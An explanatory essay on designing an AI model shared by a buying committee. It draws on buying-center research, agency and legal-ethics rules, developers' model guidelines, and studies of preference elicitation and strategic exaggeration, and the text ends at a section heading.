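# How an AI assistant can serve a buying committee whose members disagree

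## A buying committee and its AI assistant

A buying center is everyone in an organization who takes part in a particular purchase. Most companies would call it a "buying committee", although the group may never meet and seldom appears on an organization chart. Its members come from different departments and want different things from the purchase. The people who will use the product want it to work well, the people who pay for it want it cheap, and whoever has to answer for a data leak wants it secure.

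AI assistants now do some of this group's work. An assistant here means a program built on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. It can compare bids, draft questions for sellers, summarize each department's requests and, in some companies, bargain with suppliers. Developers have mostly built such programs to help one person at a time. In a buying center, an assistant that pleases the person typing may work against a colleague who has an equal right to its help.

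### The people in a buying center

Much early research on industrial purchasing looked only at the purchasing manager. Johnston and Bonoma (1981), in *The Buying Center*, credit a 1956 paper by Cyert and colleagues with first recognizing that other managers regularly took part. Robinson, Faris and Wind (1967), in *Industrial buying and creative marketing*, named this group the "buying center". Webster and Wind (1972), in *A General Model for Understanding Organizational Buying Behavior*, treated buying as a decision process that a whole organization goes through. Their model has several layers: pressures from outside the firm, the firm's structure, members' dealings with one another, and each member's motives and personality. Kemmerling and Herbst, in *A Status Quo of Buying Center Analysis*, use these layers to sort forty years of later research.

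Webster and Wind also gave the field its list of roles, originally five (user, influencer, buyer, decider and gatekeeper). Later lists add the initiator. A company replacing its customer support software can illustrate all six.

- The initiator first suggests the purchase. Here that is the head of support, whose team keeps losing customers' messages in the old system.
- Users work with the product once it arrives. These are the support agents, few of whom will ever meet a seller.
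- Influencers have a say in whether the company buys and what it buys. One is the engineer who would have to connect the new software to the customer database. In the sale of a business jet, Bonoma (2010), in *The Human Side of Selling*, counts influencers from the board of directors down to the maintenance mechanics.
- Deciders say yes or no. In this company the heads of support, security and finance do so together.
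- The buyer handles the order and the paperwork, a job that falls to a purchasing officer.
- Gatekeepers control information and access, in the wording of Marketing Dictionary's *Buying roles*. The purchasing officer is a gatekeeper as well as the buyer, because she chooses which sellers get to give a demonstration.

One person can hold several roles, and several people can share one role. Johnston and Bonoma studied 62 purchases at 31 companies by interviewing members of the buying centers. Bonoma reports that, on average, a purchase involved four departments and three levels of management, and seven people filled the six roles.

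Neither job titles nor members' own accounts are a good guide to who matters in a purchase. Bonoma warns that the person who signs the order often poses as the decider, while a mechanic nobody has thought to consult may be able to stop the purchase. In the studies that Johnston and Bonoma reviewed, people readily agreed about who had taken part in a purchase, but every participant or group claimed to be among the most important. An assistant that asks each member whose opinion should prevail will probably get about as many answers as there are members.

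Members also know less about each other's views than one might expect. Johnston and Bonoma drew a hypothetical buying center of 25 people as a network, with an arrow for each person who talks to another about the purchase. Their diagram has only 56 of the 600 possible arrows (25 × 24), so most pairs in it never discuss the purchase. If all 25 people used the same AI assistant, it would hear from everyone, unlike any human member of the group. The closest role in the older literature is one that Wind and Robertson proposed in 1982. Kemmerling and Herbst describe it as the "pin", a person who manages how members interact with each other and with outsiders.

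Buying groups may be larger today, but the counts are hard to compare. The research firm Forrester surveyed nearly 18,000 business buyers around the world in 2025. According to Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*, 13 people inside the organization and nine outside it influence the average decision. The same survey puts the buying group at 14 members for purchases with generative AI features and seven for purchases without them, so influencing a decision and belonging to the group are evidently different measures. The difference between the 13 and the seven people of 1981 is therefore weak evidence that groups have grown. Among buyers in groups of six or more, Forrester (2026) found that 94% saw clear benefits, such as broader perspectives and a better chance of getting the budget.

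Two other findings matter when designing an assistant. First, Owusu and Welch, citing Webster and Wind, note in *The Buying Network In International Project Business* that a member's personal goals may differ from the organization's. The head of support, for example, might favor a product partly because experience with it looks good on a résumé. Second, the group's structure is likely to change during the purchase, so a list of members made in March may be out of date by June. Research has tracked these changes poorly because, as Owusu and Welch point out, most studies of buying centers have used surveys or interviews at a single point in time.

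### How much buyers use AI

In Forrester's 2025 survey, 94% of buyers reported using AI somewhere in the buying process, up from 89% the year before (*B2B Buyers Make Zero-Click Number One*). Gartner (2026) surveyed 646 business buyers in August and September 2025 and found that 45% had used AI during a recent purchase. The questions differ, which may account for some of the gap. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot about suppliers could answer yes to Forrester and no to Gartner. The gap is still very large, so the two surveys together support only a rough estimate, from about half of buyers to nearly all.

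Forrester reports that 61% of buyers use private AI tools supplied by their organization. However, its predictions for 2026 apply the same figure to organizations that have such a tool for purchasing or will use one, so the share already using one is probably smaller. An employer's tool is the obvious candidate for an assistant that the whole buying committee shares.

Companies differ in how far their procurement (purchasing) departments have adopted AI. In a 2026 report by the research firm Ardent Partners, 22% of organizations were actively deploying AI in procurement and 35% were piloting it. ORO Labs, a software vendor with an interest in the findings, promotes the report. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI at scale to negotiate binding contracts.

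Rules for these systems lag behind their use. *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026) describes a Gartner survey of 213 procurement executives at organizations with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Only 18% had fully defined when AI may act alone and when a human must approve, the lowest figure among the seven kinds of preparation surveyed. In a separate survey of 101 chief procurement officers in January and February 2026, Gartner (2026) found that individuals were getting more done with AI but the gains were not yet reaching their teams. One would expect this pattern if each member had a private assistant but the group had no shared one, though other explanations also fit.

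### One agent, several principals

An agent acts on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal, and under the principal's direction. A stockbroker is her client's agent, and a company's managers are agents of its shareholders. Economists have long studied how the arrangement fails when the agent knows more than the principal or wants something different.

When an agent has several principals, helping one can hurt another, even if the agent is perfectly loyal and wants nothing for itself. If Support asks the assistant for the strongest case for an expensive product and Finance asks it for a reason to say no, the assistant can do both competently and leave the company no closer to a decision. The seller is not a principal, so the assistant can be honest and civil to it but owes it no loyalty.

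Language models are poorly prepared for this situation. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how developers train the models, starting with the format of the data. A training conversation normally has slots for the developer's standing instructions, the user's message and the model's reply, but none for a second user. When three members write to a shared assistant, the software around the model typically pastes their messages into the single user slot, with each member's name in front. The model then has to work out from the text alone who wants what and who may see what.

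The training objectives push in the same direction. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model a prompt $x$ and a good response $y$, and adjust the model to make $y$ more probable after $x$. Nothing in that setup records that a response was good for Support and bad for Finance. A later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses comparisons. People look at two responses and pick one, and developers fit a reward function $r$ that gives every response a single number. They choose $r$ to maximize

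$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

where $y^+$ is the response that the person picked, $y^-$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns the difference between two rewards into a probability.

For example, three people might compare a reply that recommends one product with a reply that recommends another, with two preferring the first and one the second. The best fit sets $\sigma$ of the difference in reward to 2/3, which makes the difference $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The difference would be the same if all three people were torn and each picked the first reply two times in three. The reward therefore doesn't distinguish a group with one firm objector from a generally lukewarm group, though a buying center would want to treat those two situations very differently.

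A model can still serve several people. A good one can read the names in front of the messages and reason about them. Some of the 26 models that Yang and colleagues tested did this fairly well, though conflict between users made nearly all of them less accurate. Yang and colleagues argue that training has given models no explicit way to represent separate people with separate claims.

### What the assistant would maximize

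Yang and colleagues also write down what a shared assistant ought to be doing. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is:

$$\text{choose } a \text{ from } \mathcal{F} \text{ to maximize } \; w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a)$$

The assistant chooses, from the actions the rules permit, the one with the largest weighted sum of the members' utilities. An action $a$ can be a recommendation, a reply, the use of a tool, or a decision to pass information on. For each of the $N$ members, the utility $U_i(a)$ measures how good the action is for member $i$, given that member's private information and level of authority. The nonnegative weight $w_i$ sets how much that member's utility counts.

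The remaining symbol, $\mathcal{F}$, is the set of permitted actions, which depends on the information the group shares and on the organization's policy. The policy contains two kinds of rules. The authority rules forbid the assistant from satisfying a junior member's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority. The disclosure rules allow it to reveal a member's private information only to people the policy authorizes.

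Unlike a weight, a rule allows no trade-offs. If the policy ranks a spending cap from Finance above any request from Support, a product that costs more than the cap is ruled out before anyone adds up utilities, however much Support likes it. Similarly, if Finance has told the assistant in confidence that a hiring freeze is coming, the assistant must not tell Support, even if doing so would quickly end the argument.

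The formula defines the problem clearly but does little to solve it, because the weights come from outside it and somebody has to find out the utilities. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. In their tests, they fix the weights, utilities and permitted actions in advance, for example by giving everyone equal weight when the task is to schedule a meeting. They leave to future work the general problem of combining people's preferences, which is most of what a company has to do when choosing software.

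### Three bids for support software

Three bids, A, B and C, remain for the support-software purchase. The heads of support, security and finance have each scored every bid from 0 to 10 for how much they like it.

| | Bid A | Bid B | Bid C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Security | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Finance | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 18 |

If we treat the scores as utilities, set every weight to 1, and assume that company policy permits all three bids, the formula reduces to the total-score rule, which chooses the option with the highest sum of scores. Bid A wins with 20, against 18 for C and 15 for B, even though Finance gave A a 2, the lowest score in the table.

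Before an assistant recommends A, someone should ask whose preferences count. The table scores only the three department heads' preferences, but the buying center also includes the support agents, the engineer and the purchasing officer. Perhaps the assistant's real principal is the company, and the department heads matter only as judges of what is good for it. Giving the three heads equal weight is also a choice, and nobody at the company has made it yet.

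The total also doesn't show how to handle Finance's 2. That score may reflect a passing complaint about price, or Finance may know something that would change the other two scores. Other combining rules, meaning procedures for turning members' scores or votes into one choice, could produce a choice other than A from the same numbers. The assistant might also do more good by getting the three heads to talk before anyone counts scores or votes.

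Finally, a seller could use information about how the committee is split. The seller of A would like to know that Finance is the only holdout, and the seller of C would like to know the same about Support. Bonoma advised salespeople to concentrate on the people in the buying company who already like the seller. A salesperson normally has to work out who those people are from meetings and phone calls, but a shared assistant has the whole table of members' positions.

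## Deciding whom the assistant acts for

A company needs a list of the people involved in a purchase before it can decide whom its assistant acts for. Johnston and Bonoma needed such a list for each of the 62 purchases they studied, and an assistant can use their method.

### Listing the people in a purchase

In each company, Johnston and Bonoma started with one person who had taken part in the purchase, usually someone in purchasing or materials management. They asked what part that person had played, whom the person had communicated with about the purchase, and what they had discussed. Then they put the same questions to the people named, and continued until they had identified everyone involved. Researchers call this snowball interviewing. A few interviewees didn't remember taking part until the interviewer described what colleagues had reported, so a call for volunteers would have missed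 them.

An assistant can do much the same by message:

1. Ask whoever requested the purchase whom they have talked to about it, and what they discussed.
2. Ask the same of everyone they name, and stop when the answers bring up nobody new.
3. Ask who could block or reshape the purchase without discussing it with anyone. Johnston and Bonoma acknowledge that their method can miss a chief executive whose known wishes guide everyone else.
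4. Ask who will have to live with the result but isn't on the list yet.
5. Repeat the questions when the purchase enters a new stage, such as negotiating the contract.

For the support software, the head of support might name the purchasing officer and the engineer. The engineer would name the head of security, and the purchasing officer would name the head of finance. The support agents might well turn up only at step 4, because nobody has talked to them about the purchase.

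How long should the list be? Johnston and Bonoma described each buying center with five measures, which they illustrated on the hypothetical 25-person network.

| Measure | What it counts | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical involvement | Levels of the hierarchy taking part | 5 of 6 |
| Lateral involvement | Departments and divisions taking part | 11 of 13 |
| Extensivity | People taking part | 25 |
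| Connectedness | Links in use, out of all possible links | 56 of 600 (9%) |
| Purchasing manager's centrality | That person's links in use, out of all possible ones | 8 of 48 (17%) |

They then looked for features of the company and the purchase that predicted these measures in the real cases. These cases included, from each company, one recent purchase of capital equipment, such as a crane or a boring mill, and one of services, such as cleaning or plant security. Buying services involved fewer people and fewer levels of the hierarchy, and took 20 weeks on average, against 27 for equipment. Support software falls between the two categories, since companies often rent it like a service but depend on it like a machine.

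Importance was a more useful predictor. The more important the members thought a purchase was, the more people, departments and levels took part. First-time purchases involved more departments than repeat purchases, but not reliably more people. Complex purchases also involved more people and levels. However, Johnston and Bonoma measured complexity by how long the purchase took, and a large group may itself make a purchase take longer. The company's annual sales made no reliable difference to any of the five measures.

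Companies that put more of their communication in writing had larger buying centers with fewer links between members. In many of these companies, a written request passed from one person to the next, and the people handling it hardly spoke to each other. An assistant that collects everyone's views by message might also reduce contact between members, which is a reason for it to tell them who else it is consulting.

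Johnston and Bonoma could not predict the purchasing manager's centrality, which ranged from zero, where the manager took no part, to 100%, where the manager exchanged information with everyone. For the other four measures, the predictors together explained between 22% and 41% of the variation. Johnston and Bonoma call the work exploratory. The sample was small, and their contact in each company chose which purchases they studied.

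Later research hasn't produced a dependable formula either. *The influence of purchase situation on buying center structure and involvement* (Lewin and Donthu, 2005) is a meta-analysis in which some relationships between the type of purchase and who took part held up well across studies, while others did not. Differences in study design accounted for a significant part of the disagreement. In *Organizational configuration as an antecedent to buying centers' size and structure*, Wood (2005) found that more formal and more centralized organizations consistently had more formal and more centralized buying centers, but he studied only one service in one area of the United States.

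An assistant can therefore use the type of purchase as a rough check on whether its list is complete. If a purchase is new and important and the list has only two names, some are probably missing, but the assistant can't tell from the type of purchase who they are.

### Sorting the list

Not everyone on the list gets to tell the assistant what to do. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, says that the assistant should give weight to its principals' instructions, and that other people's interests can still deserve weight even though their instructions don't.

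For a purchase, it helps to divide that second group again. Some people are sources of information. The assistant should ask the engineer how hard it would be to connect each product to the customer database, but the engineer can't order the assistant to drop bid B. Other people will be affected by the purchase but have nobody speaking for them, such as the company's customers, whose messages are the ones that go missing.

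The support agents are harder to classify. They know more than anyone about the daily work, so they are a source of information. They will also use the new product all day, and the head of support speaks for them only in theory. A head who wants a product with good management reports may not notice that it takes an agent six clicks to answer an email. The assistant should at least ask the agents and pass their answers on, because a group that hears about them only from their boss may mostly learn about the boss's own concerns.

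That leaves the three department heads. They can clearly give the assistant instructions, but it is much less clear whether they do so for themselves or for the company.

### The company or its members

Whom the assistant acts for can change which bid wins. Suppose the head of Support gave bid A ten points, three of them in the hope of a better résumé. If the assistant acts for the company, it should ignore those three points, so A's total falls from 20 to 17 and bid C wins with 18. If it acts for the three heads, it should count their preferences whatever the motive, and A still wins with 20.

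The first argument for acting for the company is that it bears the consequences of the purchase. The company pays for the software, signs the contract and answers for a data leak. If the head of support leaves, the company still has the contract. On this view, the department heads' scores are evidence about what is good for the company, just as an engineer's report is evidence about whether a bridge is safe.

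American lawyers work under a rule of this kind. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* (2023) is a model that states adopt, sometimes with changes. Washington State Bar News' *RPC 1.13* (2022) quotes it as saying that a lawyer for an organization represents "the organization acting through its duly authorized constituents". Constituents are the directors, officers, employees and others who make up the organization, and giving the lawyer instructions doesn't by itself make them clients.

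Under the comments to the Maine Rules of Professional Conduct's *Rule 1.13*, a lawyer must ordinarily accept the decisions that constituents make for the organization, even when their wisdom is doubtful. The duty to step in is reserved for much more serious cases. Under the Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client*, it applies to a violation of law, or of a legal duty to the organization, that is likely to injure the organization substantially. The lawyer may then have to take the matter to a higher authority, and the highest is ordinarily the board of directors, according to the D.C. Bar. Choosing the second-best support software would not meet that standard. An assistant modeled on this rule would tell the heads why it thinks they are making a mistake and then help them carry out their decision, rather than overrule them.

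Under the rule, a lawyer listens to the company's authorized people, but when three authorized members of a buying committee disagree, they can't all be speaking for the company. "Serve the company" is an incomplete instruction until someone has said which of them decides what.

One argument for acting for the members rather than the company is that the assistant deals only with the three members. Each sincerely believes that their own preference is good for the company, and the assistant has little independent information to correct them with. The members also have legitimate stakes of their own. If customer data leaks, the head of security may lose their job, while the company loses some money. Members will also tell the assistant less if they think it works for someone else. The formula from Yang and colleagues fits this view fairly well, since it has no separate term for the company's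 utility.

The law allows an agent to act for several principals, but only under strict conditions. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.7, a lawyer may represent clients whose interests conflict only if each client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing, and the lawyer reasonably believes that each will get competent and diligent help. The lawyer can't represent one of them in a claim against another in the same lawsuit. Under the official comments, the lawyer should normally warn joint clients at the outset that they can't keep secrets from each other about the matter. If the arrangement breaks down, the lawyer will ordinarily have to stop representing all of them.

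Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of American agency law, several people may appoint one agent together. An agent that acts for several principals in a transaction between them must deal fairly and in good faith with each one and tell each that it also acts for the others. It must also disclose to each principal the facts that would reasonably affect that principal's judgment, unless the principal waives the right. Department heads choosing software come close to such a transaction when they negotiate over whose budget will pay for it.

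Members may be surprised that they can have less privacy when the assistant acts for each of them than when it acts for the company. By default, joint clients all learn what matters to the decision. If Finance tells the assistant about a coming hiring freeze, Support has a strong claim to hear about it, unless everyone agreed beforehand that some things would stay private. If the company is the principal, company policy can restrict the news to Finance.

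When a company is spending its own money, the assistant should act for the company by default. The company gave the heads authority over the purchase, but not so they could improve their own résumés. The assistant can still help a member individually, for instance by drafting Support's argument for bid A. Lawyers may similarly represent both an organization and one of its members if there is no impermissible conflict of interest and each client gives informed consent, according to the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.13 Organization as Client*. Where the organization must consent, the American Bar Association requires that the consent come from the shareholders or from an appropriate official other than the person who wants the lawyer's help. Likewise, Support alone shouldn't be able to turn the company's assistant into Support's advocate.

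The default is fair only if members know about it. Under Rule 1.13, a lawyer must explain who the client is once the lawyer knows, or should know, that the organization's interests are adverse to those of the person the lawyer is dealing with. According to a comment in the Michigan Rules of Professional Conduct (*Mich. R. Prof'l. Cond. 1.13*), an official who is used to working with the organization's lawyer may forget whom the lawyer represents, though a lawyer for a large corporation needn't explain this in routine matters. An assistant probably should explain whom it acts for every time, because it is friendly, available at any hour, and answers in the same tone whether it works for the person typing or for that person's employer. The head of support could easily mention the résumé without realizing that the remark might count against bid A.

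### What the AI developers' rules settle

Companies that build language models publish rules on whose instructions a model should follow. These rules mainly address conflicts between different kinds of principal, but the members of a buying committee are usually all of the same kind.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names three kinds of parties that Claude takes instructions from: Anthropic itself, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users (the people who talk to it). Claude should generally trust them in that order, though not strictly. Their role in the conversation determines whether someone is an operator or a user, so a finance chief and a trainee who type into the chat window are both users. An operator can tell Claude to trust some users as much as it trusts the operator, or to believe what users say about their jobs.

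When an operator and a user disagree, Claude should lean toward the operator, within limits. The operator may restrict how Claude helps users but may not turn it against their basic interests, for example by having it deceive them in harmful ways. A company can therefore tell the assistant to put the company's interests ahead of the head of support's, but not to trick the head of support into revealing a private motive. Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests.

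OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns a level of authority to each instruction its models receive. Fixed rules from OpenAI come first, followed by its adjustable system rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and finally default guidelines. Within a level, a later message overrides an earlier one that it contradicts. This makes sense when one person changes their mind, but it can produce odd results when several people share a chat. Suppose Finance writes, "Leave out any bid over budget," and ten minutes later Support writes, "Compare all three bids." Both messages have user authority, so a model that applied the rule literally would follow Support only because Support wrote last.

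Each member's authority also depends on how the software passes the messages to the assistant. Members have the full authority of a user if the software pastes their messages into the user's message as plain text, but none if it passes them along as quotations, unless a higher-level instruction grants it. A programmer may make this choice as a matter of formatting, without knowing about the committee.

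These details come from the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*. OpenAI updated it on August 18, 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about what the model can do. None mentions conflicts between users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* discusses conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, not conflicts between users.

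Both companies thus leave room for an organization to specify, in the operator's or developer's instructions, which member has authority over what. Those instructions normally take priority over anything a user types later. The models' developers can't specify this themselves, because they don't know who holds which role in the organization.

### Groups with no organization above them

Both views look different when six friends use an assistant to choose a vacation house. The friends have no board, budget or officers, and the group has no interests apart from theirs. An assistant that claimed to serve the group would therefore, in practice, be following some method of combining their wishes that none of them had chosen.

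Treating the friends as separate principals works much better, because each of them agrees to share the assistant, knows that it also acts for the other five, and can stay home if the choice is unbearable. The joint-client rules also suggest that, before anyone mentions a number, the six should settle whether the assistant may tell the others if one friend privately says that $300 is the most they can pay.

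However, the assistant may not treat the friends as equals. If one of them set it up and wrote its standing instructions, that friend could have an operator's authority over the other five just for doing so. The developers' levels describe who controls the software, which is often a good guide to who should be in charge at a company but a poor one among friends.

A buying cooperative falls in between. For example, five cafés might buy coffee beans together to get a lower price, though four want the cheapest supplier and the fifth wants certified organic beans. The cooperative may well count as an organization, since according to Washington State Bar News the term in Rule 1.13 covers many forms, including unincorporated associations. If its bylaws let an elected board choose the supplier, the assistant can take the board's decision as the cooperative's. But if the bylaws cover only the price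 and the minimum order, and each café chooses its own beans, the board has no authority to give up the fifth café's organic beans for a discount, and the assistant has five principals on that point.

These cases differ in how far the members have agreed to let the group decide for them. The friends have agreed to very little, and the cafés to whatever is in their bylaws. Employees have generally accepted that their employer chooses the software they use at work. That acceptance is a stronger reason to treat the company as the principal than its paying the bill, since the friends may also have pooled their money. It also limits the company's claim, because the head of support has accepted the company's choice of software but hasn't agreed to let the company's assistant mislead them about whom it acts for.

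### A mandate for the software purchase

A mandate is a short written statement of whom the assistant acts for and who may tell it what. For the support software, it could read as follows.

> The assistant acts for the company in choosing customer support software. The heads of support, security and finance speak for the company on this purchase and choose a bid jointly, by a rule they have yet to agree on. Until they agree on one, the assistant compares the bids but does not name a winner. If they cannot agree, the chief executive decides. The purchasing officer instructs the assistant on procedure and on contact with sellers, but not on which bid to prefer. The engineer supplies facts about the customer database. Before the heads choose, the assistant asks the support agents about their work and gives all three heads the answers. The assistant may help any member argue for a bid, and it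 offers the others the same help. It tells every member that it works for the company, and before a member confides in it, it explains who may see the message. It takes no instructions from sellers. Only the three heads together, or the chief executive, can change this mandate, which ends when the company signs a contract or drops the purchase.

The company should put this text in the assistant's standing instructions and send it to every member. If only the assistant could read the mandate, it would still control the assistant's behavior, but the head of support would not know whom the assistant works for. The sentence about changes matters because members will try to change the mandate without realizing it. A member who writes "Just recommend A, we've all agreed" may be right, or may remember more agreement at a meeting than there was.

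The customers appear nowhere in this mandate. The company could have the assistant report how each bid would affect them, or it could trust the head of support to bring them up. Either choice is defensible, but the company should make it deliberately.

When an assistant has no mandate, or a vague one, the signs tend to show up in ordinary work. Its recommendation changes with whoever wrote last. It summarizes "what the team wants" when only one member has answered. Two members, asked separately, name different people who could overrule them. Someone is upset to find that a colleague has read a complaint they thought was private. The most serious sign comes late, when the company has already told a seller that it won and someone nobody had listed turns out to have the authority to stop the purchase.

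## Finding out what each member wants

Under the mandate, the heads of support, security and finance choose a bid together, so the assistant has to learn what each of them wants. Asking one well-placed person, such as the purchasing officer, to describe everyone's position saves time but works poorly, though researchers who study organizational buying have often done it.

### Why one informant is not enough

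Wilson and Lilien (1992), in *Using single informants to study group choice*, compared two ways of predicting 104 decisions by buying centers. One treated the group as an autocracy and relied on a single informant. The other used answers from several members and assumed that the majority would prevail. Asking several members gave significantly better predictions for new kinds of purchases and also for familiar ones, where a purchasing agent might be expected to know what colleagues want.

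*Informants in Organizational Marketing Research* (Van Bruggen, Lilien and Kacker, 2000) measured how much each extra informant improves accuracy. The researchers studied 67 marketing students who ran simulated companies in small teams. Each student separately recalled eight figures from the team's latest decisions, such as prices and advertising budgets, and rated their own confidence. A single informant was off by 23% on average. When the researchers combined several answers and gave more weight to the confident ones, the error fell to 18% with two informants, 11% with three and 9% with four. Only nine teams had four members, so the last figure is rough.

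Those questions had true answers, but preferences don't. If two engineers disagree about how long it takes to connect bid A to the customer database, asking a third should bring the estimate closer to the truth. But if Support gives A a 10 and Finance gives it a 2, the average of 6 doesn't estimate a true score. Van Bruggen and colleagues left attitudes out of their analysis because people really do differ in them. An assistant can therefore average answers about facts, but it should keep each member's preferences separate until the group has agreed how to combine them.

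### Asking before the members talk

The assistant should ask the three heads separately, before they discuss the bids, partly because a group's joint answers may mostly reflect what its senior member thinks. Van Bruggen and colleagues describe a study of a vehicle rental company in which sales managers and the fleet managers below them first answered questions separately, then agreed on joint answers where they had differed. The joint answers were closer to the sales managers' original answers than to the fleet managers'.

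Discussion can also leave a group with a more extreme view than its members started with, which psychologists call group polarization. Suppose three people rate a restaurant 6, 7 and 8. Any weighted average of their ratings lies between 6 and 8, but after talking it over the group might settle on 9. Rao and Steckel (1991), in *A Polarization Model for Describing Group Preferences*, allowed for this by adding a constant $k$ to the weighted sum:

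$$G(a) = k + w_1 x_1(a) + \dots + w_N x_N(a)$$

Here $G(a)$ is the group's rating of option $a$, $x_i(a)$ is member $i$'s own rating, and $w_i$ is how much that rating counts. They tested the formula on groups choosing faculty candidates and restaurants. For most groups, it was better than an ordinary weighted average at predicting ratings that hadn't been used to fit it. If $k$ is the same for every option, it can't change which bid comes first, but it can change whether the group thinks the best bid is good enough to buy. This matters when the alternative is to keep the old system.

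Chandrashekaran, Walker and colleagues (1996), in *Modeling Individual Preference Evolution and Choice in a Dynamic Group Setting*, tracked how people's beliefs and preferences changed during a real collective decision. A model that included both beliefs and social influence correctly predicted 95% of the participants' top choices. But the model needed information about who had influenced whom, which an assistant won't have when it sends out its first questions.

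The assistant can't assume that every discussion pushes people toward extremes. For a Virginia Tech dissertation, *The effect of group influence on organizational buying* (1994), 256 business students chose suppliers alone and in groups. Their choices depended on whether the problem described gains or losses. Group influence changed their choices further, but discussion did not strengthen the effect of the description.

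The assistant should record each member's score before the discussion and again after it. If Finance's score for A rises from 2 to 6, the assistant should ask why. A later Virginia Tech dissertation, *Understanding Preference Revision and Concession in Group Decisions* (2000), distinguishes revising one's preference from conceding to other people. Finance may have learned something that makes A look better, or may still dislike A and be tired of arguing. If Finance only conceded, the new score is a poor guide to how it will behave after the purchase.

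The assistant should hold back the early scores for a while after collecting them. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* reports four experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt with "hidden profiles", problems in which each member holds different facts and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. In three of the experiments, participants who received made-up information about the others' preferences found the best option less often than those who received none, because they paid less attention to the facts under discussion. Mojzisch told the British Psychological Society that 90% of group discussions begin with members exchanging their preferences. An assistant could start the meeting with what each department knows about the three bids and share the scores later.

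Asking members what they want in advance may shape their later discussion. In *From individual preference construction to group decisions*, Milch, Appelt and colleagues asked groups to choose between receiving something sooner or later. The question's wording affected groups differently depending on whether their members had already considered it alone. The assistant should therefore use the same neutral wording for everyone.

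### What to ask

People are bad at listing what they want. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) describes three studies in which participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognized as relevant. They rated the missing objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed. The researchers found the same pattern in a strategic decision at a high-tech firm. The head of support might ask for faster replies and better reports, and remember only after the contract is signed that agents also need to work from their phones.

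Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they were given category names, or were told that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Showing them sample objectives helped less. An assistant could first ask each member an open question about what they want, then say that most people forget several important objectives, and ask again under headings such as daily work, security, cost and leaving the contract.

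Next, the assistant should separate requirements from wishes. A requirement rules out any bid that fails it, while a wish only raises or lowers a bid's score. Members tend to call both "must-haves", so the assistant needs a test, such as asking, "If one bid failed on this point but was the best on everything else, would you rather buy nothing?" If Security says yes about encrypting customer data but hesitates about single sign-on, encryption is a requirement and single sign-on is a wish. The assistant should also ask where a requirement comes from. A written company policy limits what the assistant may do, but a department head's firm opinion doesn't unless the group has given that person the right to veto a bid.

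A score also needs a reason, because the same number can call for very different responses. The assistant might record Finance's view of A like this:

> On March 3, before discussion, the head of finance gave Bid A 2 out of 10 because "the price jumps in the second year." The draft contract confirms the increase. The head of finance would accept A at a fixed price, and recorded this as a wish rather than a requirement. When asked separately, the head of finance could not say whether the other bids have similar terms.

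This entry suggests that it would be useful to ask the seller of A for a fixed price and to check the contracts for B and C. The number 2 alone would not have suggested either task. The assistant should keep the member's own words next to its interpretation so that the member can correct the interpretation.

### How exaggeration spreads

So far the heads have answered honestly. Suppose they now learn that the assistant will use the total-score rule and that they can see each other's scores and change their own. Security reports its true scores throughout: 8 for A, 5 for B and 9 for C.

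| Change | Support (A, B, C) | Finance (A, B, C) | Totals (A, B, C) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: all honest | 10, 5, 3 | 2, 5, 6 | 20, 15, 18 | A |
| Finance raises C to 10 | 10, 5, 3 | 2, 5, 10 | 20, 15, 22 | C |
| Support lowers C to 0 | 10, 5, 0 | 2, 5, 10 | 20, 15, 19 | A |
| Finance lowers A to 0 | 10, 5, 0 | 0, 5, 10 | 18, 15, 19 | C |
| Support raises B to 10 | 10, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 | 18, 20, 19 | B |
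| Finance lowers B to 0 | 10, 10, 0 | 0, 0, 10 | 18, 15, 19 | C |

After Finance's second change, C wins 19 to 18, although A has the higher true total. Support can no longer make A win, but it truly prefers B to C, so it can briefly make B win, even though B is the bid with the lowest true total. After Finance's last change, C wins whatever Support reports.

Support's and Finance's scores cancel each other out between A and C, so Security's one-point preference decides the result. C may not be a bad choice, since two of the three heads prefer it to A. But adding up scores was meant to account for how strongly each member feels, and the final scores no longer show that.

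Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, analyze a general version of this contest. Several people each report a number, and a central body averages the reports to set an amount, such as how much to invest in a project. Everyone knows which way the others lean. Those who want a higher figure overstate and those who want a lower one understate, and each then goes further to offset the other. Only a limit on the permitted reports can stop this escalation. In equilibrium, every participant except possibly one sometimes hits the limit, much as Support and Finance did.

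The limits also destroy information, because people with different views all report the same extreme number. Making the scale longer doesn't restore it. In the class of games where Rausser and colleagues could work this out, extending the scale beyond a certain point didn't change how well the group did. A company that switched from a 0-to-10 scale to a 0-to-100 scale would probably just see scores of 0 and 100.

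Committee members can report extreme positions even when they disagree only slightly. In *Strategic Polarization*, Kalai and Kalai imagine a married couple in which one spouse wants 10% of their income to go to charity and the other wants 8%. If the first will make up any shortfall, the second has no reason to give anything, and they end up donating 10% and 0%. A friend who saw only the donations would think the second spouse wanted nothing to go to charity, when in fact they wanted 8%.

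### Gibbard's theorem

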